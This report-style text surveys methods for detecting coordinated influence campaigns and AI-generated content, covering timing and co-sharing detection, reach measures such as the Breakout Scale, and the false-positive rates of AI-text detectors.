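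In 2020, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues, in *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, set the window from the data instead. They collected Italian political news stories from the six months before two elections, along with the Facebook pages, groups and verified profiles that shared them. Their method works like this:

1. Find the tenth of links with the shortest time between the first share and the second.
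2. Measure how long each of these links took to reach half of its total shares.
3. Use the median of those times as the window.
4. Keep the pages that repeatedly shared the same links within the window. The minimum was five times for the 2018 election and four for 2019.

For example, if the median is 25 seconds, two shares of a story by different pages count as nearly simultaneous if they are 20 seconds apart, but not if they are a minute apart.

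| | 2018 general election | 2019 European election |
|---|---|---|
| Shares examined | 107,842 | 222,877 |
| Pages, groups and profiles | 6,217 | 8,148 |
| Coordinated networks found | 24 | 92 |
| Pages, groups and profiles in those networks | 82 | 606 |
| Coordinated shares that led to blacklisted sites | 39% | 4.9% |
| Other shares that led to blacklisted sites | 5% | 4.5% |

The blacklists came from Italian fact-checkers. In 2018, fast and repeated sharing was a good guide to which pages were promoting sites on those lists, but by 2019 it was almost no guide. Promoters may have moved to new sites not yet on the lists. Giglietto and colleagues observe that new outlets keep replacing old ones. Still, 6.8 per cent of the pages in the networks appeared on a separate list of problematic Facebook pages, compared with 0.3 per cent of other pages.

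In 2018, 27 per cent of the networks were deceptive in another way, because all their pages presented themselves as entertainment, gossip or something else unpolitical while sharing political news. Another 44 per cent consisted of openly political pages, which may have coordinated without misleading anyone about their purpose.

Setting the window from the data removes one arbitrary choice but leaves others. Any collection of links has a fastest tenth, even if nobody is coordinating. Giglietto and colleagues concede that they couldn't avoid some arbitrariness in their thresholds.

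Broniatowski (2021), in *Towards Statistical Foundations for Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Facebook*, tried to put the window on a firmer footing. He measured the gaps between successive shares of the same link in eight collections of Facebook posts, on subjects from vaccines to "wellness". Every collection contained a cluster of gaps averaging about 14 seconds and another averaging about 40. He treated the faster cluster as coordinated and the slower one as not. Under his model, the evidence from a gap of *x* seconds is:

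score = 25.8 − 1.04*x*

A gap of 10 seconds scores about +15, a gap of 25 seconds scores zero, and a gap of 40 seconds scores about −16. Broniatowski tested whether each pair of pages had an average score above zero, using a refined version of the Bonferroni correction to account for the number of pairs.

This deals with coincidences due to luck, but the results still include different kinds of coordination. The best-connected pages in the vaccine network included *The Brick Times*, *The Manchester Times*, *The Jackson Times* and *The Toms River Times*, which look like local papers posting the same links from a central source. Another network was made up of groups that share pimple-popping videos. In *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, Rogers and Righetti (2025) find timed link sharing an ambiguous measure because it doesn't settle when coordination becomes inauthentic.

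Researchers have since extended the method beyond links. *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods* (Giglietto, Marino and colleagues, 2025) describes CooRTweet, a tool that also compares images, text and audio and can work on any platform. It detected 92 per cent of known cases in early tests, but that figure does not measure how many genuine accounts it would flag.

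Some campaigns hardly synchronise their posts. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found little or no coordination over short periods in Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019, although later campaigns from both countries did show it. An operator can also stagger the posts. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls timing "trivially easy to change".

### SynchroTrap at Facebook and Instagram

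Facebook could require more than a coincidence in time because it had records that outsiders lack. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system the company ran on Facebook and Instagram. Its design was based partly on a group of 450 accounts that uploaded photos advertising diet pills. For a week, these accounts uploaded at similar times and switched among a small set of IP addresses, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded at scattered times from many addresses.

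Cao and colleagues suspected that the pattern had economic causes. Attackers have a limited number of machines, often for a limited time, and their customers want a set number of likes or followers by a deadline.

SynchroTrap matches actions by two accounts if they happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and have the same internet address or the same target, such as a page that both accounts like. It then calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two accounts' actions over a longer period, such as a week. If two accounts each log in 20 times from one address and 15 of the logins match, their similarity is 15 / (20 + 20 − 15) = 0.6. SynchroTrap links pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, which Facebook kept secret, and groups the connected accounts.

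The method doesn't examine content, but requiring a shared IP address offers some protection against flagging unrelated users when news breaks, because most people who watch the same debate do so from different homes. It offers less protection on shared connections. Facebook saw a few addresses that each served more than 100,000 users in a day.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples to estimate its precision.

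| Activity | What the accounts had in common | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook pages | The page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following Instagram users | The user they followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | The app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | Internet address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | Internet address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

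Facebook's other defences had missed at least 70 per cent of the accounts SynchroTrap found, in the cases where Facebook could compare them. This is some of the best evidence that timing is a useful signal, because it comes from a system in use on a very large network where misuse was rare.

The high precision depended partly on ignoring small groups. Facebook discarded clusters below 200 accounts because larger ones almost always proved malicious. The operator with fifty power-line accounts would therefore have escaped detection, however closely the accounts' posts coincided.

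Many of the accounts that SynchroTrap correctly flagged belonged to real people. Of those that staff reviewed for suspicious app installations, 29 per cent were fake, and attackers had taken over another 64 per cent through malware or by tricking their owners. Deleting the hijacked accounts would have punished the victims, so Facebook instead sent challenges such as CAPTCHAs and cancelled only actions that matched those of other accounts in the cluster. The challenges did not always work, since SynchroTrap caught between 5 and 15 per cent of the accounts a second time.

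### Groups that coincide in several ways

Operators may repost the same messages one week and push the same hashtag the next. A method that watches only one kind of action can miss this, and one with a fixed window can miss accounts that work more slowly. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, address both problems by building a separate network for each kind of action and replacing the window with a weight that fades over time:

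*w* = Σ e^(−*β*Δ*t*) / (*n* − 1)

The sum runs over the occasions when two accounts used the same item, such as a hashtag. Δ*t* is the time between their uses, *n* is the number of accounts that used the item, and *β* sets how quickly the evidence fades. If *β* is 0.5 per minute and eleven accounts used a hashtag, a pair that posted it two minutes apart adds e⁻¹/10, or about 0.037, to the sum. A pair that posted it ten minutes apart adds only about 0.0007. If 1,001 accounts had used the hashtag, the two-minute coincidence would add only about 0.0004. Like the rarity weighting in co-action networks, this discounts hashtags that everyone uses when news breaks.

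The method sets *β* separately for each kind of action, using the value that most clearly divides the accounts into groups. It then searches for groups that persist across the networks. In a simulation where six fake accounts took turns being active, the network for one kind of action split them into two groups, but adding a second kind of action put all six in the same group.

Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on 26 collections of accounts from known influence operations. For each campaign account that a method had grouped with others, their main measure was the share of the group that belonged to the campaign. The combined method had the best average rank, 3.12, but a much simpler method that looked for accounts mentioning the same users at the same times came close, at 3.38. Over all six measures, the simpler method ranked slightly higher. The main reason to combine actions is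 that an investigator rarely knows beforehand which one a campaign will use.

The method also puts nearly everyone into some group, because it divides the whole network whether or not anyone is coordinating. Iannucci and colleagues leave it to a human analyst to pick out the malicious groups.

### Habits that change too little or too much

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) combines regularity and sudden change in one measure. It represents an account's history as a string of characters, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. A reply, a post and a repost with long pauses between them become "p.T.r". A second string records whether each post contains text, links, hashtags, images or mentions, but not the text itself.

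The computer cuts the strings into segments, for example wherever the account paused for more than an hour, and measures how much each segment differs from earlier ones. One way to do this is to compress the segments like computer files. If two segments take up 20 bytes each when compressed separately and 24 when compressed together, the second adds little that is new, and the distance is (24 − 20) / 20 = 0.2. If they take up 38 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. An account that repeats itself produces mostly small distances, while one that changes its habits produces some large ones.

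The spread of these distances gives 20 numbers for each account, which a classifier compares with the numbers for accounts already known to be bots or people. In data on 32,056 bots and 42,773 people, the human accounts usually changed moderately, while bots hardly changed in some collections and changed drastically in others.

The classifier scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of misuse caught and has a maximum of 1. Botometer, an established bot detector that uses more than 1,000 features, scored 0.92. Behaviour change is therefore a useful sign of automation, but not the best available test for it. Automation also isn't always misuse, since Ariyarathne and colleagues include the news account @FoxNews among their examples of repetitive accounts.

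They also tested the method on coordinated accounts, including a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams and other harmful material.

| Method | F1 on the ChatGPT bots | Average F1 on 32 influence campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Posting at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Reposting the same messages | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Using the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |

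The near-perfect scores for synchrony and reposting on the ChatGPT bots may be misleading. The human accounts in that test came from collections from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A method that compares posting times could have separated the two groups by the year they were active.

The 32 campaigns are a better comparison, because the genuine accounts had discussed similar topics in the same periods. Behaviour change did best on average, although synchrony beat it on six campaigns, including one from Spain by 0.96 to 0.81. However, the classifier was trained on labelled accounts from the same campaign it was tested on. A platform could use it to find the rest of a partly uncovered campaign, but its performance on a new campaign is unknown. Each test also used equal numbers of campaign and genuine accounts, which inflates the classifier's precision.

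### The YouTube channels that paused together

The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026) uses timing alongside other evidence to investigate 26 channels that posted political news in English and Russian. The channels used AI for scripts, voices and pictures, and five had artificial newsreaders. They mixed real events with invented ones, such as the complete destruction of the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv.

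The channels posted on synchronised schedules, and eight of them stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. DFRLab doesn't calculate how likely this was to happen by chance, but a rough model gives an upper limit. If 26 unconnected channels each took one week off at random during a 30-week period, the chance that a particular eight would choose the same week would be one in 30⁷, or about one in 22 billion. There are about 1.6 million ways to pick eight channels from 26, so the chance that some group of eight would do so is at most about one in 14,000.

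The weak point is again the assumption that unconnected channels would pause independently. They might all stop over a holiday, or because a voice generator they all used had broken down. A pause at an odd time would be much better evidence of a connection than one at New Year, but DFRLab doesn't give the dates.

It therefore also relied on other links between the channels. Several carried nearly identical videos, and their names and artwork followed similar patterns. Some covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched in parallel to Ukraine. That switch is weaker evidence, since news channels follow the news, but some of these had rarely covered Ukraine before.

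The most telling clue came from two channels whose names translate as Word Power 360 and Top Stories Now. They used the same thumbnails, and some videos on the first still carried the second's branding. One channel could have stolen the material from the other, and if it had no other source, it would also have stopped posting when the other did. The wider pattern across the 26 channels makes a common operator more likely than theft, and YouTube could check by comparing the channels' login records.

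## Reach: how many people saw it

The 26 YouTube channels that DFRLab investigated had nearly two billion views. That total made them worth investigating, but it couldn't show that the same operator ran them. Reach mostly measures how much a campaign matters, and the term can refer to several quantities, so analysts have to decide which one they mean.

### Four counts of one campaign

Suppose the fifty power-line comments appear under a local newspaper's posts and get 6,000 views. The operator's own accounts and hired bots produce 1,000 of those, and real people produce the other 5,000. Of these 5,000 views, 4,000 come from readers who would have seen a real resident make the same argument further down the page anyway. Only the remaining 1,000 views reached someone who would otherwise have missed the argument.

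| Quantity | Power-line campaign | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate posts made | 50 | Anyone who can find them all |
| Views obtained | 6,000 | Anyone, if the platform shows a counter |
| Views by genuine people | 5,000 | The platform, if it can recognise fake viewers |
| Views that would not have happened without the campaign | 1,000 | Nobody directly, so it takes an experiment or a model |

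The last quantity is the campaign's counterfactual reach, and whether it is the right measure depends on the harm in question. The 4,000 readers saw no new argument, but they saw more opposition than really existed, which is the impression the operator used fifty accounts to create.

### Posting a lot without being seen

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), working with the research group AI Forensics, monitored 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated material. The accounts had published 43,798 posts in total, with more than 4.5 billion views, or roughly 100,000 per post. They published 9,898 of those posts during the monitoring period, from 13 August to 13 September 2025.

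Individual accounts differed greatly from the average. The most active account, which made fake citizen journalism, posted 374 videos in the month and averaged about 23,000 views per video. The second most active posted 187 videos and averaged fewer than 1,300. The account lucyvision0, which posted sports and animal videos, got 98 million views in the same month. None of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed.

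Across the accounts, the linear correlation between posts and views was only 0.20, so differences in posting were associated with about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation in views. Stanusch and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the few viral videos that outweigh all the rest.

Mass posting can still make sense for the operator because each extra video is another chance to go viral. Suppose each video has a 1 in 500 chance. An account that posts once a day has about a 6 per cent chance of at least one viral video in 30 days. An account that posts ten times a day has about a 45 per cent chance, because 1 − (499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45. Most accounts that post ten times a day will still finish the month with hundreds of videos that hardly anyone watched, or with one viral video that accounts for nearly all their views.

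These figures don't show that TikTok could find such accounts by counting posts or views, because the researchers found them by content. They set up a TikTok account, watched videos to the end if they looked AI-made, and skipped the rest within five seconds, so that TikTok would recommend more AI-made videos. They then removed accounts that didn't post AI-generated material. The sample therefore contains accounts that TikTok was already recommending, and it has no comparison group of people who film their own videos. Accounts that don't post AI-generated material may have similar figures. For example, a busy news outlet may post ten times a day, and a popular comedian may get 98 million views in a month.

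One account in the study, realscarytok, suggests how late a platform can act. It specialised in false news stories presented as real footage, and by 13 September it had 85 million views on 1,333 videos. It became inaccessible on 17 October, and Stanusch and colleagues assume that TikTok removed it. If so, the removal came more than a month after the account had reached that total. The same operator had at least two other accounts.

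### Would people have seen it anyway?

Coordinated accounts often repost what other people have written, which makes their contribution hard to isolate. A user may see a post through a fake account and then see it again through a friend. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, come at this problem by asking how well placed the coordinated accounts were to spread a post. They used tweets about the 2019 British general election and worked through each cascade, meaning a post and all its reposts, as follows:

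1. They reconstructed who reposted from whom. Twitter's data credited every repost to the original author, so they assumed that users had reposted from the most recent reposter they followed.
2. They counted the ordinary accounts that had reposted directly from a coordinated one.
3. They calculated the highest count that the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved from any positions in that cascade.
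4. They divided the actual count by the highest possible one.

For example, Ann writes a post, and Bob, Cat and Dan repost it from her. Three more people repost it from Bob, and one reposts it from Cat. If Cat's is the only coordinated account, its count is one. The highest count for any single account is three, which both Ann and Bob have, so the ratio is 1/3.

Di Marco and colleagues calculated this ratio for 4,116 cascades. The ratio was high mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts. In larger cascades it often settled at about 0.1, so the coordinated accounts achieved around a tenth of what the best placement would have given them. Nobody had verified that these accounts were deceptive, and some may have belonged to party activists who openly worked together.

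The results differed for campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. The researchers built a network of who reposted whom and simulated the spread of a message that started from all of a campaign's accounts at once. Each account that received the message had a single 30 per cent chance of passing it to each neighbour. They compared this spread with that from an equal number of the network's most central accounts, and from accounts picked at random. In most of the Iranian networks, and in the one from Ecuador, the campaign's accounts spread the message more widely than the central ones. Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally spread it less widely. The number of accounts in a campaign explained little of the difference.

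Neither method measures how many views would not have happened without the campaign. In the British cascades, someone who reposted from a coordinated account counts as influenced even if their friends were about to share the same post. The simulation shows how far a message could travel from certain positions, but it doesn't rerun the debate without the campaign.

A campaign account adds less to a post's spread when ordinary accounts share the post too. For example, a genuine user might follow one campaign account and one ordinary account that both share a post. If each independently has a 30 per cent chance of getting the user to pass it on, the chance that the user shares it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 per cent. Without the campaign account it would be 30 per cent, so the campaign adds 21 percentage points. That addition shrinks with each further ordinary account that shares the post, and with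 five ordinary accounts it is only about 5 points.

A platform could measure a campaign's effect properly by hiding the campaign's posts from a random sample of users and comparing what the two groups went on to see and share. But it would have to knowingly leave the campaign visible to everyone else. Di Marco and colleagues' methods avoid this problem because they use data from campaigns that have already ended, so they can't help a platform while a campaign is running.

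### What removal saves

In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) propose a metric called **prevented dissemination**, which estimates the audience a post loses when a platform removes it. They measured how quickly Facebook posts by news providers attract engagement, and used the results to build a model that predicts how much more a post will get. Suppose the model predicts 1,000 likes, comments and shares over a post's lifetime. If Facebook removes the post after 760, the removal prevents 240, or 24 per cent.

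One study of public posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian found that removals prevented only 24 to 30 per cent of predicted engagement. An earlier study using the same idea, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), looked at posts by American news sources around the time of the attack on the US Capitol. Some posts disappeared, after a median of 21 hours. By then 3,843 of them had collected 3.8 million engagements, and the removals prevented 21.2 per cent of the predicted total.

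In a rough model where the rate of new engagement halves every nine and a half hours, removing a post after 21 hours prevents only about a fifth of its engagement, while removing it after five hours prevents about 70 per cent. Real posts are much less regular, since Edelson and colleagues found that a small share of posts attracts much of the engagement, but the early hours still matter most.

A rule that waits for a post to become popular builds in some of this delay. If a platform reviews posts only when they pass 10,000 views, it can prevent at most a sixth of the views of a post that would have reached 12,000, but up to 99 per cent of the views of one that would have reached a million. Waiting therefore lets through a smaller share of the views when the potential audience is larger, provided that reviewers act as soon as the post crosses the threshold.

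### The Breakout Scale

View counts are a poor guide to whether a campaign has spread beyond its own network. OpenAI (2025) described an operation whose YouTube channel, presented by an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. The operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts.

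Investigators therefore often grade campaigns by where their material ends up. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) sets out six categories for doing this. Nimmo was then director of investigations at Graphika and later joined OpenAI, which uses the scale in its reports. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the power-line comments.

| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
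| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | Opponents of the line read the comments on X |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one | The same opponents also meet them on Facebook |
| Three | It spreads in several communities on several platforms | Parents' and gardening groups on both networks discuss them |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A regional newspaper quotes a fake resident |
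| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for governor repeats the quotation |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The state suspends the project |

An analyst can apply the scale as soon as a campaign comes to light, using evidence that other people can check. Brookings points out that this doesn't require measuring whether the targets changed their behaviour. The categories are ranks, so Category Four doesn't mean twice the effect of Category Two, and a campaign in the higher category may not have more readers. A video with ten million views inside one community on one platform is in Category One, but a campaign can reach Category Five if a politician with few readers repeats one of its posts.

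### OpenAI's cases in 2026

OpenAI did not assign a category to the operation that asked ChatGPT for comments about data centres and electricity bills. It reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", which would put the operation near the bottom of the scale. In the same report, OpenAI placed the second Chinese campaign, about tariffs and technology, in Category One. Most of that campaign's posts drew little or no visible engagement.

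The International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, did slightly better. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute's website. Typical posts got few views, but Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

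Reach had little to do with how OpenAI found the operation. The company first investigated AI-generated posts on social media, which led it to the website. Counting copies would have been a better way to detect the site itself, since 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled had appeared elsewhere first. One was a paper on migration that the site attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

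In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that reached further by hiding behind organisations and journalists that seemed independent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives three ratings for them:

- the Russian operation, "Dark Clark", was in Category Five, the highest that OpenAI had given to any operation it disrupted;
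- articles from the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", were in Category Four;
- social media comments from the same Iranian operation were in Category Two.

The Iranian case is almost a controlled comparison, because the same operators tried both methods. Their batches of comments drew few likes, views or replies. But they also invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Those followers are the possible audience, and nobody outside the outlet knows how many of them read the articles. At least one of the places that carried the articles is hard to describe as mainstream media. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*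 (2026) traced one fake author to the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't check posts before publication.

The Russian operation got its rating because of events in Peru and Poland. Its operators said they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed many Poles. Peruvian and Polish media reported on the subject, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

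One politician's reaction was enough for Category Five, regardless of the number of readers. Analysts could argue for Category Six, because a Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and a school that follows a forged instruction has taken concrete action. They could also argue for a lower rating, because OpenAI found that the operators had exaggerated by taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore checked the operators' claims against press reports.

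The rating describes the whole operation, not what AI added to it. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create public material. It is therefore risky to read the ratings as a trend. In May 2024, none of the five operations in OpenAI's report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The rise to 5 by October 2026 shows that AI users now include some capable propagandists, but not that AI gave them their audience.

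OpenAI found that, across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. A social network that watches only for clusters of fake accounts may therefore miss the campaigns with the largest audiences, because real readers and reporters do most of the sharing.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

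A platform can also limit reach without deciding whether anything is misuse. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, but each message carries a hidden counter that the user's phone raises when they forward it. Once a message is at least five forwards away from its original sender, the app marks it with a double arrow and the words "Forwarded many times". Since April 2020, users have been able to forward a message with this label to only one chat at a time, compared with up to five for an ordinary message. This limit is a content-blind version of the friction that Frischmann and Benesch want governments to require.

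The counter measures how many times a message has been passed along in a chain, not how many people have seen it. A message that passes through five people, one after another, gets the label after reaching only those five. An operator who sends the original to 500 groups may reach 100,000 people before any copy is labeled. Copying the text into a new message resets the counter to zero.

In a simple model, the limit slows a message but doesn't stop it by itself. Suppose every group has 200 members, and two of them forward whatever they receive. If each sends the message to five new groups, the number of groups it reaches grows tenfold at every step, and it gets to 1,000 groups in three steps. If each can send it to only one, the number doubles at every step, and reaching 1,000 groups takes ten steps. The message still reaches them unless people lose interest or someone has time to correct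 it.

Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with a more realistic simulation, based on data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They adapted a model of how diseases spread to test the five-chat limit, and found that it delayed messages considerably but didn't stop highly viral ones. After WhatsApp introduced the stricter one-chat limit in 2020, the company said that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 per cent. The drop suggests that a little inconvenience changes what people do, but it doesn't measure how many of the lost messages were harmful or how many people switched to copying and pasting.

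The label has also helped researchers study how much viral material is AI-made. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard described messages that WhatsApp users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had agreed to share in late 2023. They examined those marked "Forwarded many times" and found AI-generated material in about 1 per cent. They used the label to select messages, but still had to look at each one to judge whether AI had made it. Their estimate is three years old, and tools for making realistic video have improved so much since then that the share today could be very different.

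### Choosing what to review first

Reach is best used to decide where scarce attention should go, which is how the Indian study used it. A platform can do the same with suspicious posts. Suppose a detector gives one post a 90 per cent chance of belonging to a fake campaign, but the platform expects only 200 more people to see it. Another post has a 20 per cent chance and an expected 50,000 further views. Multiplying each post's probability by its expected views gives 180 expected views of misuse for the first and 10,000 for the second, so a reviewer should start with the second.

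The calculation uses future views because a reviewer can't undo past ones. A post with a million views that has stopped spreading belongs lower in the queue than a post with a thousand views that are doubling every hour. A model like the one Edelson and colleagues built would help here, and they suggest using it to decide which posts moderators should check first.

Reviewing popular posts first also does less harm than treating their popularity as evidence against them. An honest post loses nothing if a reviewer looks at it and leaves it alone, but an automatic limit on fast-growing posts would hold back breaking news, as Keller warned.

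Ranking by reach can miss evidence of mass production in videos that few people watch. The ten most active accounts in the TikTok figures posted 1,748 videos in the month, and only 358 of them passed 10,000 views. If TikTok had reviewed only videos above that line, it would have skipped about 80 per cent of what these accounts posted. That would be sensible if the harm came from each view separately, but a mistake if the platform wanted to find the operators, because a person who looks at 187 nearly identical videos can recognise mass production even if almost nobody watched them.

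Some influence campaigns also don't need many viewers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for operations that seek to go viral but falls short for others. It cites a service that used Claude to run fake personas for paying clients and that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. Anthropic called for additional ways of assessing operations that build relationships and settle into communities, because some operators prefer lasting accounts to viral posts. The paper's proposed framework would look at three things that are harder to observe than a view count: individual conversations between people and AI systems, how far fake personas have become part of a community, and the information that models contain.

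### Misuse without an audience

In other cases the number of viewers hardly matters. A criminal who clones a woman's voice from a video and phones her father, pretending that she has been arrested and needs bail money, reaches only one person. A pupil might use an app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and send it to 30 others at their school. The picture would be at the bottom of any queue ranked by reach, although everyone whose opinion matters to the victim may have seen it.

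Handling these harms relies more on people and systems that judge content. A classifier in the image app could block the pupil's request before the picture is made. If the picture is made anyway, a report from the victim should go to the front of the review queue, however few views the picture has. Counting and matching become useful again only after a reviewer has confirmed what the picture is. The platform can then use its perceptual hash to help block further copies.

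Fraud lies in between, because each victim sees a private conversation while the criminals run many of them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation. A phone company or messaging service might notice that one group of accounts had contacted thousands of strangers in a week. This measure, called fan-out, would detect a call centre that uses cloned voices but not a person who makes a single call.

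## False positives: how often each method flags genuine users

A phone company that looked for accounts contacting thousands of strangers would also flag pollsters and hospitals that text appointment reminders. When misuse is rare, these false positives can outnumber the correct flags even if the detector is rarely wrong.

Suppose a social network has one million accounts and a hidden operator runs 1,000 of them. A detector catches 90 per cent of the operator's accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 900 accounts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to the operator, a measure known as precision.

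The general formula is:

precision = *mc* / (*mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Here *m* is the share of all accounts involved in misuse, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. Catching more of the operator's accounts barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 but still flagged 1 per cent of genuine accounts would have a precision of 9 per cent. A detector that caught 900 would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 per cent to reach 50 per cent precision. To reach 95 per cent, it could flag only about one genuine account in 21,000.

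### Requiring two signals

A platform can reduce these mistakes by flagging an account only when two tests both mark it as suspicious. Suppose one test checks whether accounts share links within seconds of one another, and the other checks whether they log in from the same network. Each catches 90 per cent of the operator's accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones. If the tests' errors are independent, requiring both catches 81 per cent of the operator's accounts (0.9 × 0.9) and wrongly flags one genuine account in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Precision rises to 89 per cent.

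But the same innocent habit can often trigger both tests. Colleagues in a newsroom work together, so they share links within seconds of one another and use the same network. If the login test flags 30 per cent of the genuine accounts that the timing test has already flagged, instead of 1 per cent, precision falls to 21 per cent.

| Rule | Operator's accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
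|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two signals with independent errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Two signals that often err together | 810 | 2,997 | 21% |

To learn how often two tests flag the same genuine users, a platform has to run both on the same sample of accounts that it knows to be genuine and count how many trigger both. It can't get this figure by multiplying the tests' published error rates.

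### Detectors of AI-written text

Social media posts are usually short, which makes it harder to tell whether an AI wrote them. Many detectors score each token (a word or part of a word) by how predictable it is to a language model, then average the scores. An average over ten tokens varies much more than one over 200, just as ten coin tosses come up 70 per cent heads much more often than 200 do. A threshold that flags few long human texts may therefore flag many short ones.

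Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for this effect:

false-positive rate at length *n* = 1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀))

If a detector's threshold is *z* standard deviations above the average human score for texts of length *n*₀, it flags a share 1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀)) of human texts of length *n*, where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. For a threshold that flags 1 per cent of human texts of length *n*₀, *z* is 2.33. On texts a quarter as long, the square root is 0.5, so the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average and the detector flags about 12 per cent of human texts.

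The formula works for detectors, such as Binoculars, whose average score on human text stays the same at every length. Binoculars compares how well two language models predict a text. Janga and Zhan tested it on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of human texts at 200 tokens. They also set a separate threshold for each length, which kept the false-positive rate at about 5 per cent on average but caught few of the short AI texts.

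| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged with the 200-token threshold | AI texts caught with a threshold for that length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

If the fifty power-line comments had 50 tokens each and these rates held, Binoculars with the separate threshold would catch about 11 of them. It would also flag about 500 of 10,000 comments from genuine residents, for a precision of about 2 per cent.

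A simpler detector, which uses only the likelihood of each token, erred in the other direction. With a threshold set for 200-token texts, it flagged 1 per cent of human texts at 10 tokens, because short human texts get lower scores. But even with a threshold set for 10 tokens, it caught less than 4 per cent of AI texts. At 50 tokens, it flagged about 5 per cent of human texts overall, but 13 per cent of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8 per cent of the news at the same threshold. Janga and Zhan want detectors to return no verdict when a text is too short, and advise against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone.

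The choice of detector matters as much as the length of the text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set thresholds so that nine detectors would each flag 1 per cent of human texts. RADAR flagged 61 per cent of human texts cut to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1 per cent at that length, but the share of AI texts it caught fell from 72 to 32 per cent. Binoculars was stable at every length they tried, unlike in Janga and Zhan's test. The two teams used different texts and thresholds, so a platform would have to test a detector on its own users' posts.

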